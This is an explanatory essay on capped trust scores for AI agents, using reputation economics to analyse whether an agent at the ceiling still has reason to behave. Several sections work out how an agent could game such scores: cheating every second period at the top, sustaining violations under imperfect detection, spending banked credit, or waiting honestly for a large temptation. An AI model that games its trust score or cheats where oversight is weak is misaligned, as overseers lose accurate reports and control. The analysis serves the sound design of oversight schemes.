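# Capped trust scores and the incentive of an AI system to keep behaving well at the top

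## Trust scores, ceilings and the incentive to behave

A trust score is a number, based on an agent's recorded conduct, that others use to decide how far to rely on that agent. Auction sites and discussion forums have kept such scores for their users since about 2000. Several systems now keep them for AI agents, which are programs, usually running on a language model, that carry out tasks, call software tools and deal with other programs on someone's behalf. Agents with good scores generally get more freedom. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026), a framework for handing work from one agent to another, describes a system in which agents with little trust face caps on transaction value and mandatory oversight, while agents with good reputations work with almost no interference. The developers of KavachOS, a permission system for AI agents, recommend that a person approve every sensitive action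 by an agent that scores below 20 out of 100.

Most such scores have a ceiling, the highest value they can take or show. Suppose an agent with a score of 100 out of 100 completes another task honestly, and its score stays at 100. What would it have lost by cheating, for instance by passing off a fabricated result as finished work?

Under the rules in *Toward Standardized Cross-Vendor Agent Tool Trust Management in Autonomous Networks* (2026), every newly admitted tool is in this position, because its score starts at 100 and can only fall and recover. In the proposal's worked example, a penalty of 60 with a weight of 0.3 takes off 18 points and leaves 82. The points come back as the penalty decays over periods without further anomalies. So the answer in points is 18, for a while. That could be a heavy loss or no loss at all. It depends on what others do differently at 82 from what they do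 at 100, and on whether anyone notices the violation in the first place. (A violation, here and throughout, is any act that the scheme exists to deter.)

### Sorting and motivating

A trust score can serve two purposes, and a ceiling affects them differently. Jurca and Faltings (2007), in *Obtaining Reliable Feedback for Sanctioning Reputation Mechanisms*, call these purposes signalling and sanctioning. Their example of signalling is a market of web services. Each provider runs the same program for every client, but some services are better than others, so past feedback helps a new client pick a good one. Their example of sanctioning is a barber, who can shave each customer carefully or rush the job and collect the same fee. Feedback is useful here because a sloppy shave loses the barber later business, and the threat of that loss can outweigh the time saved.

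Economists make the same distinction between hidden information (the buyer does not know what the seller is like) and hidden action (the buyer does not see what the seller does). Bar-Isaac and Tadelis (2008), in *Seller Reputation*, discuss both and regard a mixture of the two as the realistic case. For example, the quality of a restaurant meal depends on the chef's talent, which past meals reveal, and on whether the chef paid for fresh ingredients today.

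A ceiling makes trust scores less useful for sorting agents because it removes detail. An agent with fifty clean tasks and an agent with five thousand may both score 100, so a user cannot tell which is more proven. This can happen without any change in the agents' conduct. The concern about incentives applies only to an agent that could behave well or badly and whose choice depends on how its score would change as a result.

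### How the scores move

Four update rules cover most of the published schemes, and they treat an agent at the top quite differently.

The simplest scoring rule uses fixed steps and keeps the score between 0 and a ceiling $M$. Good conduct moves a score $s$ to $\min(M, s+g)$, where $g$ is the step up, and a violation moves it to $\max(0, s-k)$, where $k$ is the penalty. If $M = 10$, $g = 1$ and $k = 3$, an agent at 10 stays at 10 after good conduct and drops to 7 after a violation. KavachOS works roughly this way and deducts five points for each denied request.

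An exponential moving average blends the old score with the latest outcome:

$$s' = \alpha s + (1-\alpha) z$$

Here $z$ is 1 for good conduct and 0 for a violation, and $\alpha$ is the weight of the past. With $\alpha = 0.9$, an agent's score of 1.00 stays there after good conduct and falls to 0.90 after a violation. Further good conduct raises it to 0.91, then 0.919. A score that starts below 1 can approach the ceiling but never reaches it. *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (2026) applies this rule to language-model agents that negotiate with one another repeatedly, with $z$ graded between 0 and 1 according to how obstructive each counterpart has been.

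A rolling-window score is the share of good outcomes among an agent's last $n$ tasks. With $n = 100$, a single violation lowers a perfect score from 1.00 to 0.99. With no further violations, the score returns to 1.00 after 100 more tasks, when the violation leaves the window. *SAFEFLOW* (2025), a protocol that controls what information agents may see and influence, bases its trust estimate on an agent's latest 100 operations and considers promotion once the estimate passes a threshold such as 0.98.

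The last rule averages counted successes and failures over the whole record. Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, derive it from the statistics of two-outcome events. After $r$ good outcomes and $f$ bad ones the expected chance of a good outcome next time is

$$\frac{r+1}{r+f+2}$$

which puts a newcomer at 0.5, and an agent with seven good outcomes and one bad at 8/10, or 0.8. *Deliberative Curation* (2026) builds on this score to set the voting weight of AI agents in a shared knowledge base and the roles open to them. Each new outcome counts for less as the record grows. A violation takes an agent with seven clean outcomes from 0.889 to 0.8, while an agent with 998 clean outcomes goes from 0.999 to 0.998.

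Jøsang and Ismail therefore offer a forgetting factor, which shrinks the old counts a little before each new outcome is added. This also caps the score, although the scheme sets no explicit ceiling. With a factor of 0.9, the count of good outcomes can never exceed 10, so the score can never exceed 11/12, or about 0.92. A violation at that ceiling lowers the score by about 0.08, however long the agent has behaved well.

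Some schemes also lower high scores when an agent is inactive. *Deterministic Conflict Resolution for Shared Memory in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) uses the ratio of correct to total outcomes but moves an inactive agent's score back toward 0.5 with a half-life of 30 days. An agent at 1.0 that stops working falls to 0.75 after 30 days. Under a rule like this, honest work still benefits an agent at the top because it keeps the score from falling.

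### Where the limit sits

"The score stops at 100" can describe three different arrangements.

If the limit applies to the stored score, points earned beyond 100 are lost, and an 18-point penalty takes an agent at the cap down to 82. If the limit applies only to the displayed score, the system keeps counting past 100. An agent with 130 points then drops to 112 after the same penalty and still shows 100.

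A limit on benefits is harder to see from outside, because the score may keep rising after it has stopped bringing new benefits. On EvoMap, a network where AI agents publish work for other agents to reuse, scores run from 0 to 100. According to EvoMap's *Reputation System*, the largest bounties become available at 65, and the network accepts an agent's self-reported figures at full value from 70 upward. The last thirty points add nothing to these two benefits, but they may still be useful to the agent as banked credit, which is past good conduct beyond what the top benefits require that absorbs later penalties.

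The discussion site Slashdot had all three limits at once. Its "karma" score rose and fell as other users rated a person's comments. By default, according to O'Reilly's *Moderation Configuration Variables*, the site's software kept karma between −25 and 50 and let users above 25 post comments with a bonus point. Karma above that threshold brought no further bonus, but a user at 50 could lose about 25 points to bad ratings before losing the bonus. The site's FAQ from the early 2000s says that users saw only a word, from "Terrible" to "Excellent", while the database kept an integer. In the FAQ, the site's founder, writing as CmdrTaco, explained that the cap was to stop people from "running up insane karma scores, and then being immune from moderation". When users complained that they could earn no more near the ceiling, he replied that they already had their bonus point and asked what more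 they wanted.

His reply leaves open whether users who wanted nothing more still had a reason to post well, and that takes a little algebra.

### The incentive condition

In the theory of repeated games, the discount factor, $\delta$, is a number between 0 and 1 that gives the present value of one unit of benefit received one period later. The continuation value, $V(s)$, is the discounted sum of the benefits that an agent with a score of $s$ can expect from now on. If the top score brings a benefit of 1 in every period and the agent keeps it forever, then with $\delta = 0.95$ its continuation value is $1 + 0.95 + 0.95^2 + \dots = 20$. With $\delta = 0.5$, it is 2. The discount factor reflects both impatience and the chance that there will be no next period because the agent is withdrawn or the scheme closes. Bar-Isaac and Tadelis count it among four things that decide how well reputation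 works, along with how uncertain buyers are about the seller, how fast they learn, and how strongly their demand responds to what they learn.

Now compare the agent's two options. Write $T$ for the temptation, which is what it gains at once from a violation compared with behaving well, and $p$ for the probability that someone notices and records the violation. Let $s^+$ be the score after good conduct and $s^-$ the score after a penalty. Good conduct leads to a future worth $\delta V(s^+)$. A violation brings $T$ now, followed by $V(s^-)$ with probability $p$ and $V(s^+)$ otherwise, since an unnoticed violation looks like good conduct. The agent does at least as well by behaving if

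$$T \le \delta \, p \, [V(s^+) - V(s^-)]$$

The temptation to misbehave must be no larger than the product of the discount factor, the detection probability, and the difference in continuation value between the two scores.

Suppose the agent whose top score is worth 20 loses its benefits for three periods after a recorded violation, then returns to the top. The difference in continuation value is $1 + 0.95 + 0.9025$, or about 2.85. If half of all violations are recorded, the right-hand side is $0.95 \times 0.5 \times 2.85$, about 1.35. The scheme therefore gives the agent a reason to resist only violations worth less than about 1.35 periods of benefits. The 20 hardly matters here, because the agent keeps about 17 of it even when penalized.

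False alarms weaken the incentive further. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) simulates a marketplace where satisfied buyers sometimes complain by mistake, so a flat penalty in proportion to complaints would hit honest sellers too. To spare them, the paper proposes penalizing only complaints above the usual rate of mistaken ones. Without such an allowance, $p - q$ replaces $p$ in the condition, where $q$ is the probability that good conduct draws a penalty.

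The credit earned by good conduct does not appear in the condition, and intuition about ceilings tends to get this wrong. Under the moving average with $\alpha = 0.9$, an agent at 0.50 goes to 0.55 if it behaves and 0.45 if it is caught in a violation. An agent at 1.00 stays at 1.00 if it behaves and drops to 0.90 if it is caught. Behaving earns the first agent 0.05 and the second nothing, but the gap between the two outcomes is 0.10 for both. If benefits rise in proportion to the score, both agents have the same incentive to behave.

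Fan, Tan and Whinston (2005), in *Evaluation and Design of Online Cooperative Feedback Mechanisms for Reputation Management*, prove that under exponential smoothing, with prices proportional to the score, an online seller's incentive to be honest depends neither on its present score nor on the length of its record. For an item worth 1, a saving of 0.7 from shipping inferior goods and a discount factor of 0.95, their formula implies that honesty is the better policy at every score if $\alpha$ is below about 0.97.

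They also show that the incentive can disappear without a ceiling. When a site adds up ratings, the next point is worth almost nothing to a seller who already has thousands, and always being honest is not the seller's best policy. When a site averages all past ratings, each new one moves the score less than the one before, and after a long enough history cheating becomes profitable. The smoothing result means that the incentive can also survive with a ceiling.

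The gap can still disappear at a ceiling. If every score from 80 to 100 brings the same benefits and a violation lowers the score by five points, an agent at 100 that behaves well afterwards loses nothing from one violation. $V(95)$ is lower than $V(100)$ only to the extent that the agent expects more penalties, deserved or not, before its score recovers.

There is also a limit to how far a harsher penalty can widen the gap. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models agents in blockchain markets, where a new identity can be cheap. An agent that can discard its record and start again never has to accept a future worth less than a newcomer's, minus the cost of switching. An agent that knows it is about to leave has no future to lose. Fan and colleagues find that, under every scoring rule they examine, a seller does best by cheating in its last period with an identity.

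People disagree about how a ceiling changes the gap and whether the gap affects an AI system's behavior at all. Some argue that a ceiling removes the incentive to behave well, because an agent at the top has nothing left to earn and, under lenient rules, little to lose. Others argue that fear of losing the top score is enough, because a violation puts the best benefits at risk. CmdrTaco's reason for capping karma suggests a third position, that schemes should limit how much credit a score can hold so that nobody can build up credit through good conduct and use it up on violations. Still others hold that trust scores help select reliable AI systems but do not motivate them.

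## The case that a ceiling removes the incentive

Fan and colleagues found that exponential smoothing gives an agent at the top the same incentive as every other agent, which is a good reason to doubt that ceilings matter. But this result depends on how a moving average recovers. After a violation, the gap between the agent's score and the score it would otherwise have had shrinks by the same fraction each period, whatever the score. When scores move in fixed steps instead, a loss at the top can disappear much sooner than the same loss lower down, so the case against ceilings is strongest for these scores.

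### One violation at 5 and at 10

Suppose an agent's trust score can range from 0 to 10. Good conduct raises the score by one, a violation lowers it by one, and the scheme detects every violation. Each period, the agent receives a benefit equal to its score, and the discount factor is 0.9. The agent is deciding whether to commit a single violation now, and will behave well afterwards either way.

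| Periods later | From 5, behaves | From 5, cheats | Discounted loss | From 10, behaves | From 10, cheats | Discounted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 4 | 1.80 | 10 | 9 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 7 | 5 | 1.62 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 3 | 8 | 6 | 1.46 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 4 | 9 | 7 | 1.31 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 5 | 10 | 8 | 1.18 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 6 | 10 | 9 | 0.53 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 7 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
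| Total | | | 7.90 | | | 0.90 |

An agent loses 7.9 by cheating at a score of 5, but only 0.9 by cheating at a score of 10. If it cheats at 5, it falls two steps behind an agent that stayed honest, because it drops one step while the honest agent gains one. It stays two steps behind until the honest agent reaches 10, then starts to catch up. If it cheats at 10, it falls only one step behind, because the honest agent can't rise any further, and it catches up in the next period.

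The missing reward for good conduct and the quick recovery therefore both reduce the loss from a violation at the top, though the missing reward reduces it less, proportionally. It cuts the initial gap from two steps to one. If that one-step gap lasted forever, the loss would still be 9, but the quick recovery reduces it to 0.9. On a ladder with no top, neither effect would occur, and the loss would be 18 at any score well above the floor.

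The incentive starts to weaken below the ceiling. The loss from a violation is about 11.4 at a score of 1, 4.1 at 8 and 2.6 at 9. Patience usually strengthens reputational incentives, but it hardly helps at the top. As the discount factor approaches 1, the loss at a score of 5 rises to 11, but the loss at 10 can never exceed 1, which is one step's benefit for one period.

If cheating always brings an immediate gain of 2, honesty is the better choice at a score of 5 and cheating is the better choice at 10. An agent that plans ahead does best to climb honestly to 10 and then cheat in every second period. It receives 12 when it cheats and 9 in the next period, when it behaves honestly, so it averages 10.5, against 10 for an agent that stays honest. It does not cheat at 9, partly because falling to 8 would delay its return to 10, where cheating loses it less.

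### When the cost is zero

So far each step in the score has brought its own benefit, but published schemes often group scores into tiers, within which every score brings the same permissions or benefits. If 8, 9 and 10 form one tier, an agent at 10 loses no benefits from a single violation, so even a tiny gain makes it worthwhile. The agent could cheat twice in a row, drop to 8 and still be in the tier. If it alternates between cheating and behaving, it never leaves the tier.

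A reporting system for online messages has a similar allowance by design. *Sandi* (Durak, Laine and colleagues, 2024) describes a server that scores people and organizations who write to strangers. Recipients can report a message as inappropriate, and the server updates each sender's score at the end of a fixed period, such as a week. The paper's example rule has a maximum score $M$ and a tolerance of $k$ reports. If a sender in good standing receives fewer than $k$ reports, its score rises a little, unless it is already at $M$. Exactly $k$ reports leave the score unchanged, and each further report lowers it.

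Under this rule, a sender below the maximum loses its step up at the $k$-th report. A sender at the maximum, $M$, has no step up to lose, so the same report doesn't penalize it. Recipients see only a coarse band, such as "high" or "very high", so a sender well inside the top band can exceed the tolerance by some margin before recipients see any change.

Durak and colleagues included the tolerance because even the best senders will eventually attract reports. They prove that a rational sender whose recipients are also rational will avoid "too many" reports in a period until it decides to leave the system. This gives the sender a real incentive to stay near the tolerance, but at the maximum the score does nothing to discourage misconduct within that tolerance.

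A limit on the displayed score can hide a much larger reserve. Suppose an agent has a raw total of 1,000, the scheme displays anything above 100 as 100, and each violation subtracts 10. The display stays at 100 through the first 90 violations and drops to 90 on the 91st. Even if the agent cheats in every period, the first visible loss is 91 periods away, and at a discount factor of 0.9 the agent gives a loss that distant less than 0.01% of the weight of an immediate one. Each violation uses up some of the reserve, but the agent has little reason to care until the reserve is nearly gone.

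### How often an agent can cheat

An agent with no such reserve can still cheat regularly. Suppose good conduct adds one step, a violation removes $k$ steps, and a share $v$ of the agent's interactions are violations. The score gains $1-v$ steps per interaction on average and loses $vk$. It holds steady when the two are equal, which gives

$$v = \frac{1}{k+1}$$

If each violation lowers the score by $k$ steps, the agent can commit one violation in every $k+1$ interactions. This amounts to half of all interactions with a one-step penalty and a quarter with a three-step penalty. An agent that cheats each time it returns to 10 has an average score of $10 - k/2$, or 8.5 with a three-step penalty. If the top tier extends down to $10-k$, it can do this forever without losing any benefit.

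Imperfect detection raises the sustainable share of violations, because an undetected violation earns a step up just as honest work does. If the scheme records violations with probability $p$, the share is about $1/(p(k+1))$. With a three-step penalty and a 50% chance of detection, an agent could cheat in half of its interactions, though it would get no credit for steps up earned while already at the cap.

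Moving averages have a sustainable share too. Arcaklioglu and Eksin (2026), in *Dynamic Persuasion*, model a seller of refurbished phones who can admit that a phone is bad or pass it off as good. Each honest admission pushes the seller's score toward 1 and each detected lie pushes it toward 0, while undetected lies leave it alone. If buyers detect a fraction $\gamma$ of the lies, the seller can hold its score at $r$ by lying about a share

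$$\frac{1-r}{1-(1-\gamma)r}$$

of its bad phones. With perfect detection this is $1-r$, so a seller with a score of 0.95 is lying about 5% of them. If only 30% of lies come to light, a seller with the same score is lying about 15%.

The seller in this model may not want a perfect score. In Arcaklioglu and Eksin's main example, 30% of phones are good, buyers detect 30% of lies, and a buyer loses as much on a bad phone as they gain on a good one. A seller that never lies keeps its score at 1 and makes a sale in 30% of periods. When the score adjusts slowly, the seller does best by claiming that half of its bad phones are good. Its score then settles at about 0.77, and it makes a sale in 42% of periods.

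The extra profit depends on buyers taking the score at face value. If they know the detection rate and correct for it, the seller earns no more by managing the score than by always lying or never lying, whichever is more profitable. At this detection rate, complete honesty is also the best policy against face-value buyers if a bad phone harms buyers at least 3.3 times as much as a good one benefits them.

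### Long records

An average of all past outcomes has no explicit ceiling below 1, but it produces much the same problem as the record grows. Suppose an agent scored by Jøsang and Ismail's rule receives a benefit equal to its score in each period, and the discount factor is 0.9. After 8 successes, a failure lowers the score from 0.900 to 0.818 and reduces the discounted value of the agent's future benefits by about 0.53. After 998 successes, a failure reduces that value by only 0.009.

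The same decline occurs in a well-known model of careers, even though reputation in that model has no upper limit. Holmstrom (1999), in *Managerial Incentive Problems*, considers a manager whose talent is at first unknown to everyone, including the manager. Output in each period is the sum of talent, effort and random noise. Employers see only the total, and they pay in advance for the output they expect. Effort therefore doesn't raise the manager's current pay, but it raises later wages because higher output makes the manager look more talented.

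Employers combine their previous estimate of talent with each new observation. Let $h_1$ be the precision of their initial belief (the inverse of its variance) and $h_\varepsilon$ the precision of one period's output as evidence of talent. Observation number $t$ then receives the weight

$$\frac{h_\varepsilon}{h_1 + t\,h_\varepsilon}$$

If the two precisions are equal, the weight is 1/2 for the first observation, 1/11 for the tenth and 1/1,001 for the thousandth.

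Effort falls as the weight on new evidence falls. *Motivational Ratings* (Hörner and Lambert, 2018) uses a version of the model in which effort $a$ reduces the manager's payoff by $a^2/2$, which makes 1 the efficient level. With equal precisions, a discount factor of 0.9 and no retirement date, the manager's effort is 1.56 in the first period, 0.53 in the tenth and 0.009 in the thousandth. The last two figures match the losses from a failure under the counted average because the weights on new evidence are identical.

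Employers know how much effort to expect and allow for it, but the manager has to supply it anyway, since slacking would look like a lack of talent. The incentive disappears as employers become sure of their estimate of that talent, whether the estimate is high or low. A manager with a long record of mediocre output stops trying at the same rate as a star. The model therefore supports the worry about long records, but it applies equally to agents who are not at the top.

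It also suggests a remedy. If talent drifts over time, old evidence goes stale and the weight employers put on new evidence settles at a constant level, so their estimates follow an exponential moving average. With a weight of 0.1 on each new observation, the manager in the example supplies an effort of about 0.47 indefinitely, which is below the efficient level. Hörner and Lambert find that a rating designed to maximize effort may count old successes against a worker, so that the worker has to keep producing new ones.

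A rolling window also stops the decline, at a level that depends on the window's length. With benefits equal to the score and a discount factor of 0.9, a violation reduces the system's discounted future benefits by 0.59 if the window holds 10 tasks and by 0.09 if it holds 100. *Optimal Windows for Aggregating Ratings in Electronic Marketplaces* proposes ways to choose the length that makes honesty the best policy under the widest range of conditions.

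### Resting on a reputation

If customers can see that a seller with an excellent reputation has little reason to work, they may stop paying extra for excellent reputations. *Who Wants a Good Reputation?* (Mailath and Samuelson, 2001) models a market where competent firms choose between high and low effort, while inept firms can manage only low effort. Customers see noisy results, and competent firms work hard to distinguish themselves from inept ones.

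In the lecture notes *Reputation in Markets*, Wolitzky (2024) explains why reputation stops motivating effort if a firm's competence never changes. After a long enough run of good results, customers are almost certain that the firm is competent. One bad result would barely change their minds, so the firm can stop making an effort. But a competent firm that makes no effort is no better than an inept one. Customers who foresee this will not pay more for a near-perfect record, so no firm has a reason to build one. Leaving aside strategies in which firms randomize, competent firms therefore never work hard, even at the start.

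This is the most damaging form of the argument, because the loss of incentive at the top spreads to every lower score. It is less of a threat to a trust scheme that grants fixed permissions at fixed scores. An agent that reaches the top tier of such a scheme gets its extra freedom even if everyone expects it to make less effort there, so it still has a reason to raise its score. The problem also goes away in the market model if firms are occasionally replaced by new ones of unknown competence. Customers can then never be certain that a firm is competent, and if effort is not too burdensome, there is an equilibrium in which competent firms always make it.

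Vong (2019) argues in *The Dual Role of Ratings* that transparent ratings may let competent sellers build a reputation and then "rest on their laurels". His alternatives deliberately keep customers uncertain. In the simplest, a competent firm gets a rating of 1 if its latest result was good and 0 if it was bad, and an inept firm always gets 0. Customers who see a 0 cannot tell an unlucky competent firm from an inept one, so each new result matters.

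Even this rating motivates a firm less when customers start out confident that it is competent. Suppose a good result is worth 1 to a customer, the discount factor is 0.9, and a firm gets a good result 90% of the time if it works hard and 10% of the time if it does not. According to Vong's condition, the rating can sustain effort that costs up to 0.52 if customers initially give the firm a 50% chance of being competent, but only up to 0.20 if they are 95% sure.

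Low effort at the top can also be part of a scheme that works fairly well overall. Ekmekci (2011), in *Sustainable reputations with rating systems*, studies sellers whose customers see a public rating but not the past results behind it. As Vong describes the equilibrium, the seller makes little effort at the best rating, even though customers pay a high price there. At the ratings between the worst and the best, the seller works hard to reach the top, partly for the chance to make less effort once there.

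The incentive also depends on what kind of event customers learn from. Wolitzky presents a model by Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn in which a firm invests in quality and customers learn about it from occasional breakthroughs. Each breakthrough proves that quality is currently high and raises the firm's reputation to its maximum. A firm already near the maximum has little to gain from another breakthrough, so it stops investing until its reputation drifts below a cutoff. If customers learn from breakdowns instead, the pattern reverses and firms with high reputations invest. Many agent trust scores mainly record violations, which makes them closer to the breakdown case.

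### What the argument assumes

An agent at the top of the ladder loses little from a violation because the penalty is small and recovery is quick. If an agent at 10 needed ten periods of good conduct to regain one lost step, it would lose 5.9 instead of 0.9 from the same one-step penalty, even with the ceiling still in place. Larger penalties would also increase the loss, and a three-step penalty would take an agent from 10 out of the tier that runs from 8 to 10. The 0.9 figure is based on the scheme catching every violation. If it caught only half of them, the expected loss at 10 would fall to 0.45.

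For the argument to hold, an agent at the top must also have something to gain from a violation. The examples here keep that gain constant across scores, but an agent with more freedom may have more to gain. Gatta and colleagues identify conditions under which the gain from exploiting a reputation grows faster than the value of keeping it.

The argument also assumes that the agent does these calculations or has learned to behave as if it did. To cheat at 10 but not at 5, an agent must have some idea of where the ceiling is and how soon it can regain a lost step, and it must want what it would gain by cheating. A human seller can learn how the score works over years of trading. A language-model agent that never sees its score and doesn't remember earlier tasks has little basis for behaving differently at 10 than at 5.

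## The case that fear of losing the top score is enough

In the ladder example, cheating at a score of 10 lost the agent little because the penalty was a single step. People who see no harm in a ceiling can accept that arithmetic without blaming the ceiling. An agent at 10 receives the best benefits on offer in every period, and at a discount factor of 0.9 its future benefits are worth 90. A one-step penalty takes away 0.9 of that, or 1%. On this view, the agent has plenty to lose, and the problem is that the scheme puts so little of it at risk.

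### Why sellers protect a good name

Economists have long made this argument about sellers whose reputations cannot get any better. *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance* (Klein and Leffler, 1981) examines when a firm will deliver the quality it promised if no court enforces the promise and its managers place no value on honesty. The paper assumes that customers share everything they learn, so a firm that sells poor goods as good ones loses all its future high-quality sales. Even then, the firm will cheat if competition has pushed the price down to the cost of making good products, because the sales it would lose earn it nothing extra.

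The firm stays honest only if the price includes a large enough premium over cost. The premiums it earns in every period must together be worth more than the one-time gain from selling poor goods at the high price. Klein and Leffler show that such a premium exists under fairly mild conditions. At an interest rate of 5%, it exists as long as a cheating firm would not increase its output by more than 20 times. They find the idea in Adam Smith, who wrote in 1776 that goldsmiths and jewelers earned more than equally skilled workers because people entrusted them with precious metals.

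Shapiro (1980), in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation*, calculates how large the premium has to be. Buyers in this model judge a seller by the quality it delivered last time. Let $c(q)$ be the cost of making a product of quality $q$, $c(q_0)$ the cost of the lowest quality on the market, and $r$ the interest rate per period. The price that just keeps a seller honest is

$$p(q) = c(q) + r\,[c(q) - c(q_0)]$$

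The premium equals one period's interest on the amount the seller could save by cheating once. Suppose a good product costs 100 to make, the poorest costs 60, and the interest rate is 5%. The premium is then 2, so the price is 102. An honest seller earns 2 in every period from now on, worth 42 today. A seller that cheats and leaves the market earns 102 − 60, also 42.

Sellers need a larger premium to stay honest when buyers detect quality less reliably or later. In this example, the premium rises from 2 to 20 if buyers recognize the true quality only one time in ten. If they always recognize it but only after several periods, the premium grows roughly in proportion to the delay.

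Shapiro points out in the published version, *Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations* (1983), that the premium also repays sellers for building a reputation. In the example, a newcomer loses 40 because it has to sell its first good product at the price of a poor one, and the later premiums are worth exactly 40 to it.

An established seller in these models has reached its ceiling and earns the same premium each period. It behaves well because it wants to keep that premium, so the lack of any further reward is not a problem in itself. But these sellers lose the entire value of their good name if a lapse is discovered, while an agent on the one-step ladder returns to the top within two periods. The argument also works only if the top score brings something the agent would miss.

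### Larger penalties on the ladder

Suppose a violation now lowers the score by five steps instead of one. If the scheme catches an agent at 10 cheating, the agent drops to 5, then climbs back through 6, 7, 8 and 9. Its discounted loss is 4.50 + 3.24 + 2.19 + 1.31 + 0.59, or about 11.8. The penalty is five times as large as before, but the loss is 13 times as large, because a deeper fall also takes longer to recover from.

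A penalty of $k$ steps from the top costs the agent

$$L(k) = \sum_{j=1}^{k} \delta^j (k+1-j)$$

If the scheme detects violations with probability $p$, the expected loss is $p\,L(k)$. The smallest penalty that deters a temptation $T$ at the top is therefore the smallest $k$ for which $L(k)$ is at least $T/p$. For a very patient agent, $L(k)$ is close to $k(k+1)/2$, so the penalty needs to grow only with the square root of $T/p$. If the detection probability halves, a penalty about 40% larger deters the same temptation.

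| Penalty in steps | Discounted loss from a recorded violation at 10 | Lowest detection probability that deters a gain of 2 | Total score lost before full recovery, undiscounted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | none is enough | 1 |
| 2 | 2.61 | 77% | 3 |
| 3 | 5.05 | 40% | 6 |
| 5 | 11.83 | 17% | 15 |
| 7 | 20.74 | 9.6% | 28 |
| 10 | 37.24 | 5.4% | 55 |

With perfect detection, a two-step penalty is enough to deter the gain of 2 that made cheating worthwhile under the one-step rule. If the scheme detects only 10% of violations, a five-step penalty has an expected loss of 1.2, so the agent still cheats. A seven-step penalty is needed to deter it. Below a detection probability of 5.4%, wiping out the whole score isn't enough, and the scheme would have to slow the recovery or expel the agent permanently. An agent at 10 would lose its full 90 if expelled, which deters a gain of 2 as long as the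 scheme catches at least 2.2% of violations.

Larger penalties do little to deter agents at the bottom of the ladder. An agent at 0 has no steps to lose, so with a recorded violation it loses only the step up it would otherwise have earned, which is worth about 5.9. At 10% detection the expected loss is 0.59, however large the official penalty is. These agents need other controls, such as the human approval that the developers of KavachOS recommend for low-scoring agents.

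If scores from 8 to 10 form a single tier, an agent with a score of 10 that receives a five-step penalty is out of that tier for three periods.

### When the temptation varies

These calculations hold the temptation at 2, but an agent may face many small temptations and an occasional huge one. Aperjis, Zeckhauser and Miao (2014) model this case in *Variable temptations and black mark reputations*. For example, in each round a client meets a random contractor and decides whether to hire them. If the contractor does the job properly, both earn 1. If the contractor betrays the client, the client loses 1 and the contractor earns $1 + x$, where $x$ is a temptation that varies from job to job and that only the contractor can see. Clients know how many black marks (recorded betrayals) each contractor has. They hire contractors with fewer marks than some cutoff and never hire the rest.

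Whether a contractor does the job properly depends on the usual incentive condition, adjusted for false alarms. The discount factor is the contractor's chance of surviving to the next round, and the penalty for a recorded betrayal is one more black mark.

Suppose contractors have a 95% chance of surviving each round, and 90% of betrayals and 1% of honest jobs leave a mark. If temptations are spread evenly between 0 and 10, removing contractors after one mark deters all betrayals, because a contractor would resist any temptation up to about 14. If temptations range up to 20, a contractor under the same rule betrays clients in 14% of jobs. If contractors are removed only after two marks, they betray clients in 31% of jobs while their record is clean and 14% once they have one mark.

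The contractors with the best records are therefore the least careful, because they can get a mark and still be hired. Aperjis and colleagues prove that this holds for every cutoff above one. Clients may still prefer a lenient rule. When temptations range up to 20, clients do best with a cutoff of two, because a cutoff of one leaves too few contractors to hire.

Some temptations are too large for any penalty within the scheme to deter. In one of the paper's examples, contractors have a 60% chance of surviving each round. The temptation is worth 2 in nine out of ten jobs and 10 in the other. Even under the one-mark rule, a contractor risks a future worth only about 2.6, so it resists the small temptation and gives in to the large one.

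The prospect of the large temptation helps keep the contractor honest the rest of the time, because it can profit from that temptation only if it is still in business. Without it, if every temptation were 1 or 2 and 2 came up 60% of the time, the contractor would give in to the 2s and clients would stop hiring. An agent that behaves well in ordinary work may therefore be waiting for a temptation large enough to be worth cheating for.

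Clients can also suspend a contractor after each black mark instead of excluding it forever. Aperjis and colleagues derive the shortest suspension that limits betrayals to half of all jobs, the rate at which hiring breaks even. For temptations up to 20, their formula gives a suspension of 4 rounds if 90% of betrayals leave a mark, 8 rounds if 50% do, and 53 rounds if 20% do.

In this model, clients who can see how many jobs a contractor has completed cannot safely tolerate any more marks than clients who can't, even if the contractor has completed thousands. This is because a contractor's incentive to behave well depends on how many more marks it can collect before it loses work.

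### How much history a score needs

In *Efficiency and Robustness of Binary Feedback Mechanisms in Trading Environments*, Dellarocas (2003) examines a system with a shorter rating history. A seller auctions one item per period and, after taking the payment, decides whether to make an effort that costs $c$. The item turns out bad with probability $\alpha$ if the seller makes the effort and with a higher probability $\beta$ if not. Buyers leave a positive or negative rating, and the site shows roughly how many of the last $N$ ratings are negative.

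In the best equilibrium (a pattern of behavior that nobody gains by departing from), a seller with no negative ratings always makes the effort. With each negative rating, the seller makes the effort less often, and buyers bid less because they expect this. Fear of lower bids keeps a seller with a perfect record working.

A longer record doesn't improve the best result that the site can achieve. For any $N$, effort becomes just worthwhile when a negative rating reduces the present value of the seller's future profits by $c/(\beta-\alpha)$. The whole loss comes from the next sale when $N = 1$, while with $N = 30$ the price falls much less but stays lower for about 30 sales. For a patient seller with $\alpha = 0.01$ and $\beta = 0.99$, one negative rating lowers the next price by about $1.02c$ when $N = 1$ and $0.035c$ when $N = 30$. Dellarocas proves that publishing the seller's entire history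 would do no better than showing only the latest rating.

This differs from the rolling-window example, where the loss from a violation was much smaller under a 100-task window than under a 10-task one, because the benefits there were fixed at the share of good outcomes. Buyers in Dellarocas's model lower their bids as much as needed to sustain effort, but they can do so only if the item is valuable enough for the price to fall that far. At a discount factor of 0.9, a good item must be worth at least 1.2 times the cost of effort when $N = 1$, 2.2 times when $N = 10$ and 12.6 times when $N = 100$. Long windows therefore work only where honest sellers have very wide margins.

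Short windows have a further advantage if sellers can easily change their names. To stop sellers from shedding a bad record this way, the site has to start every newcomer with the worst possible record. This harms honest newcomers more as $N$ grows, so showing a single rating is strictly best.

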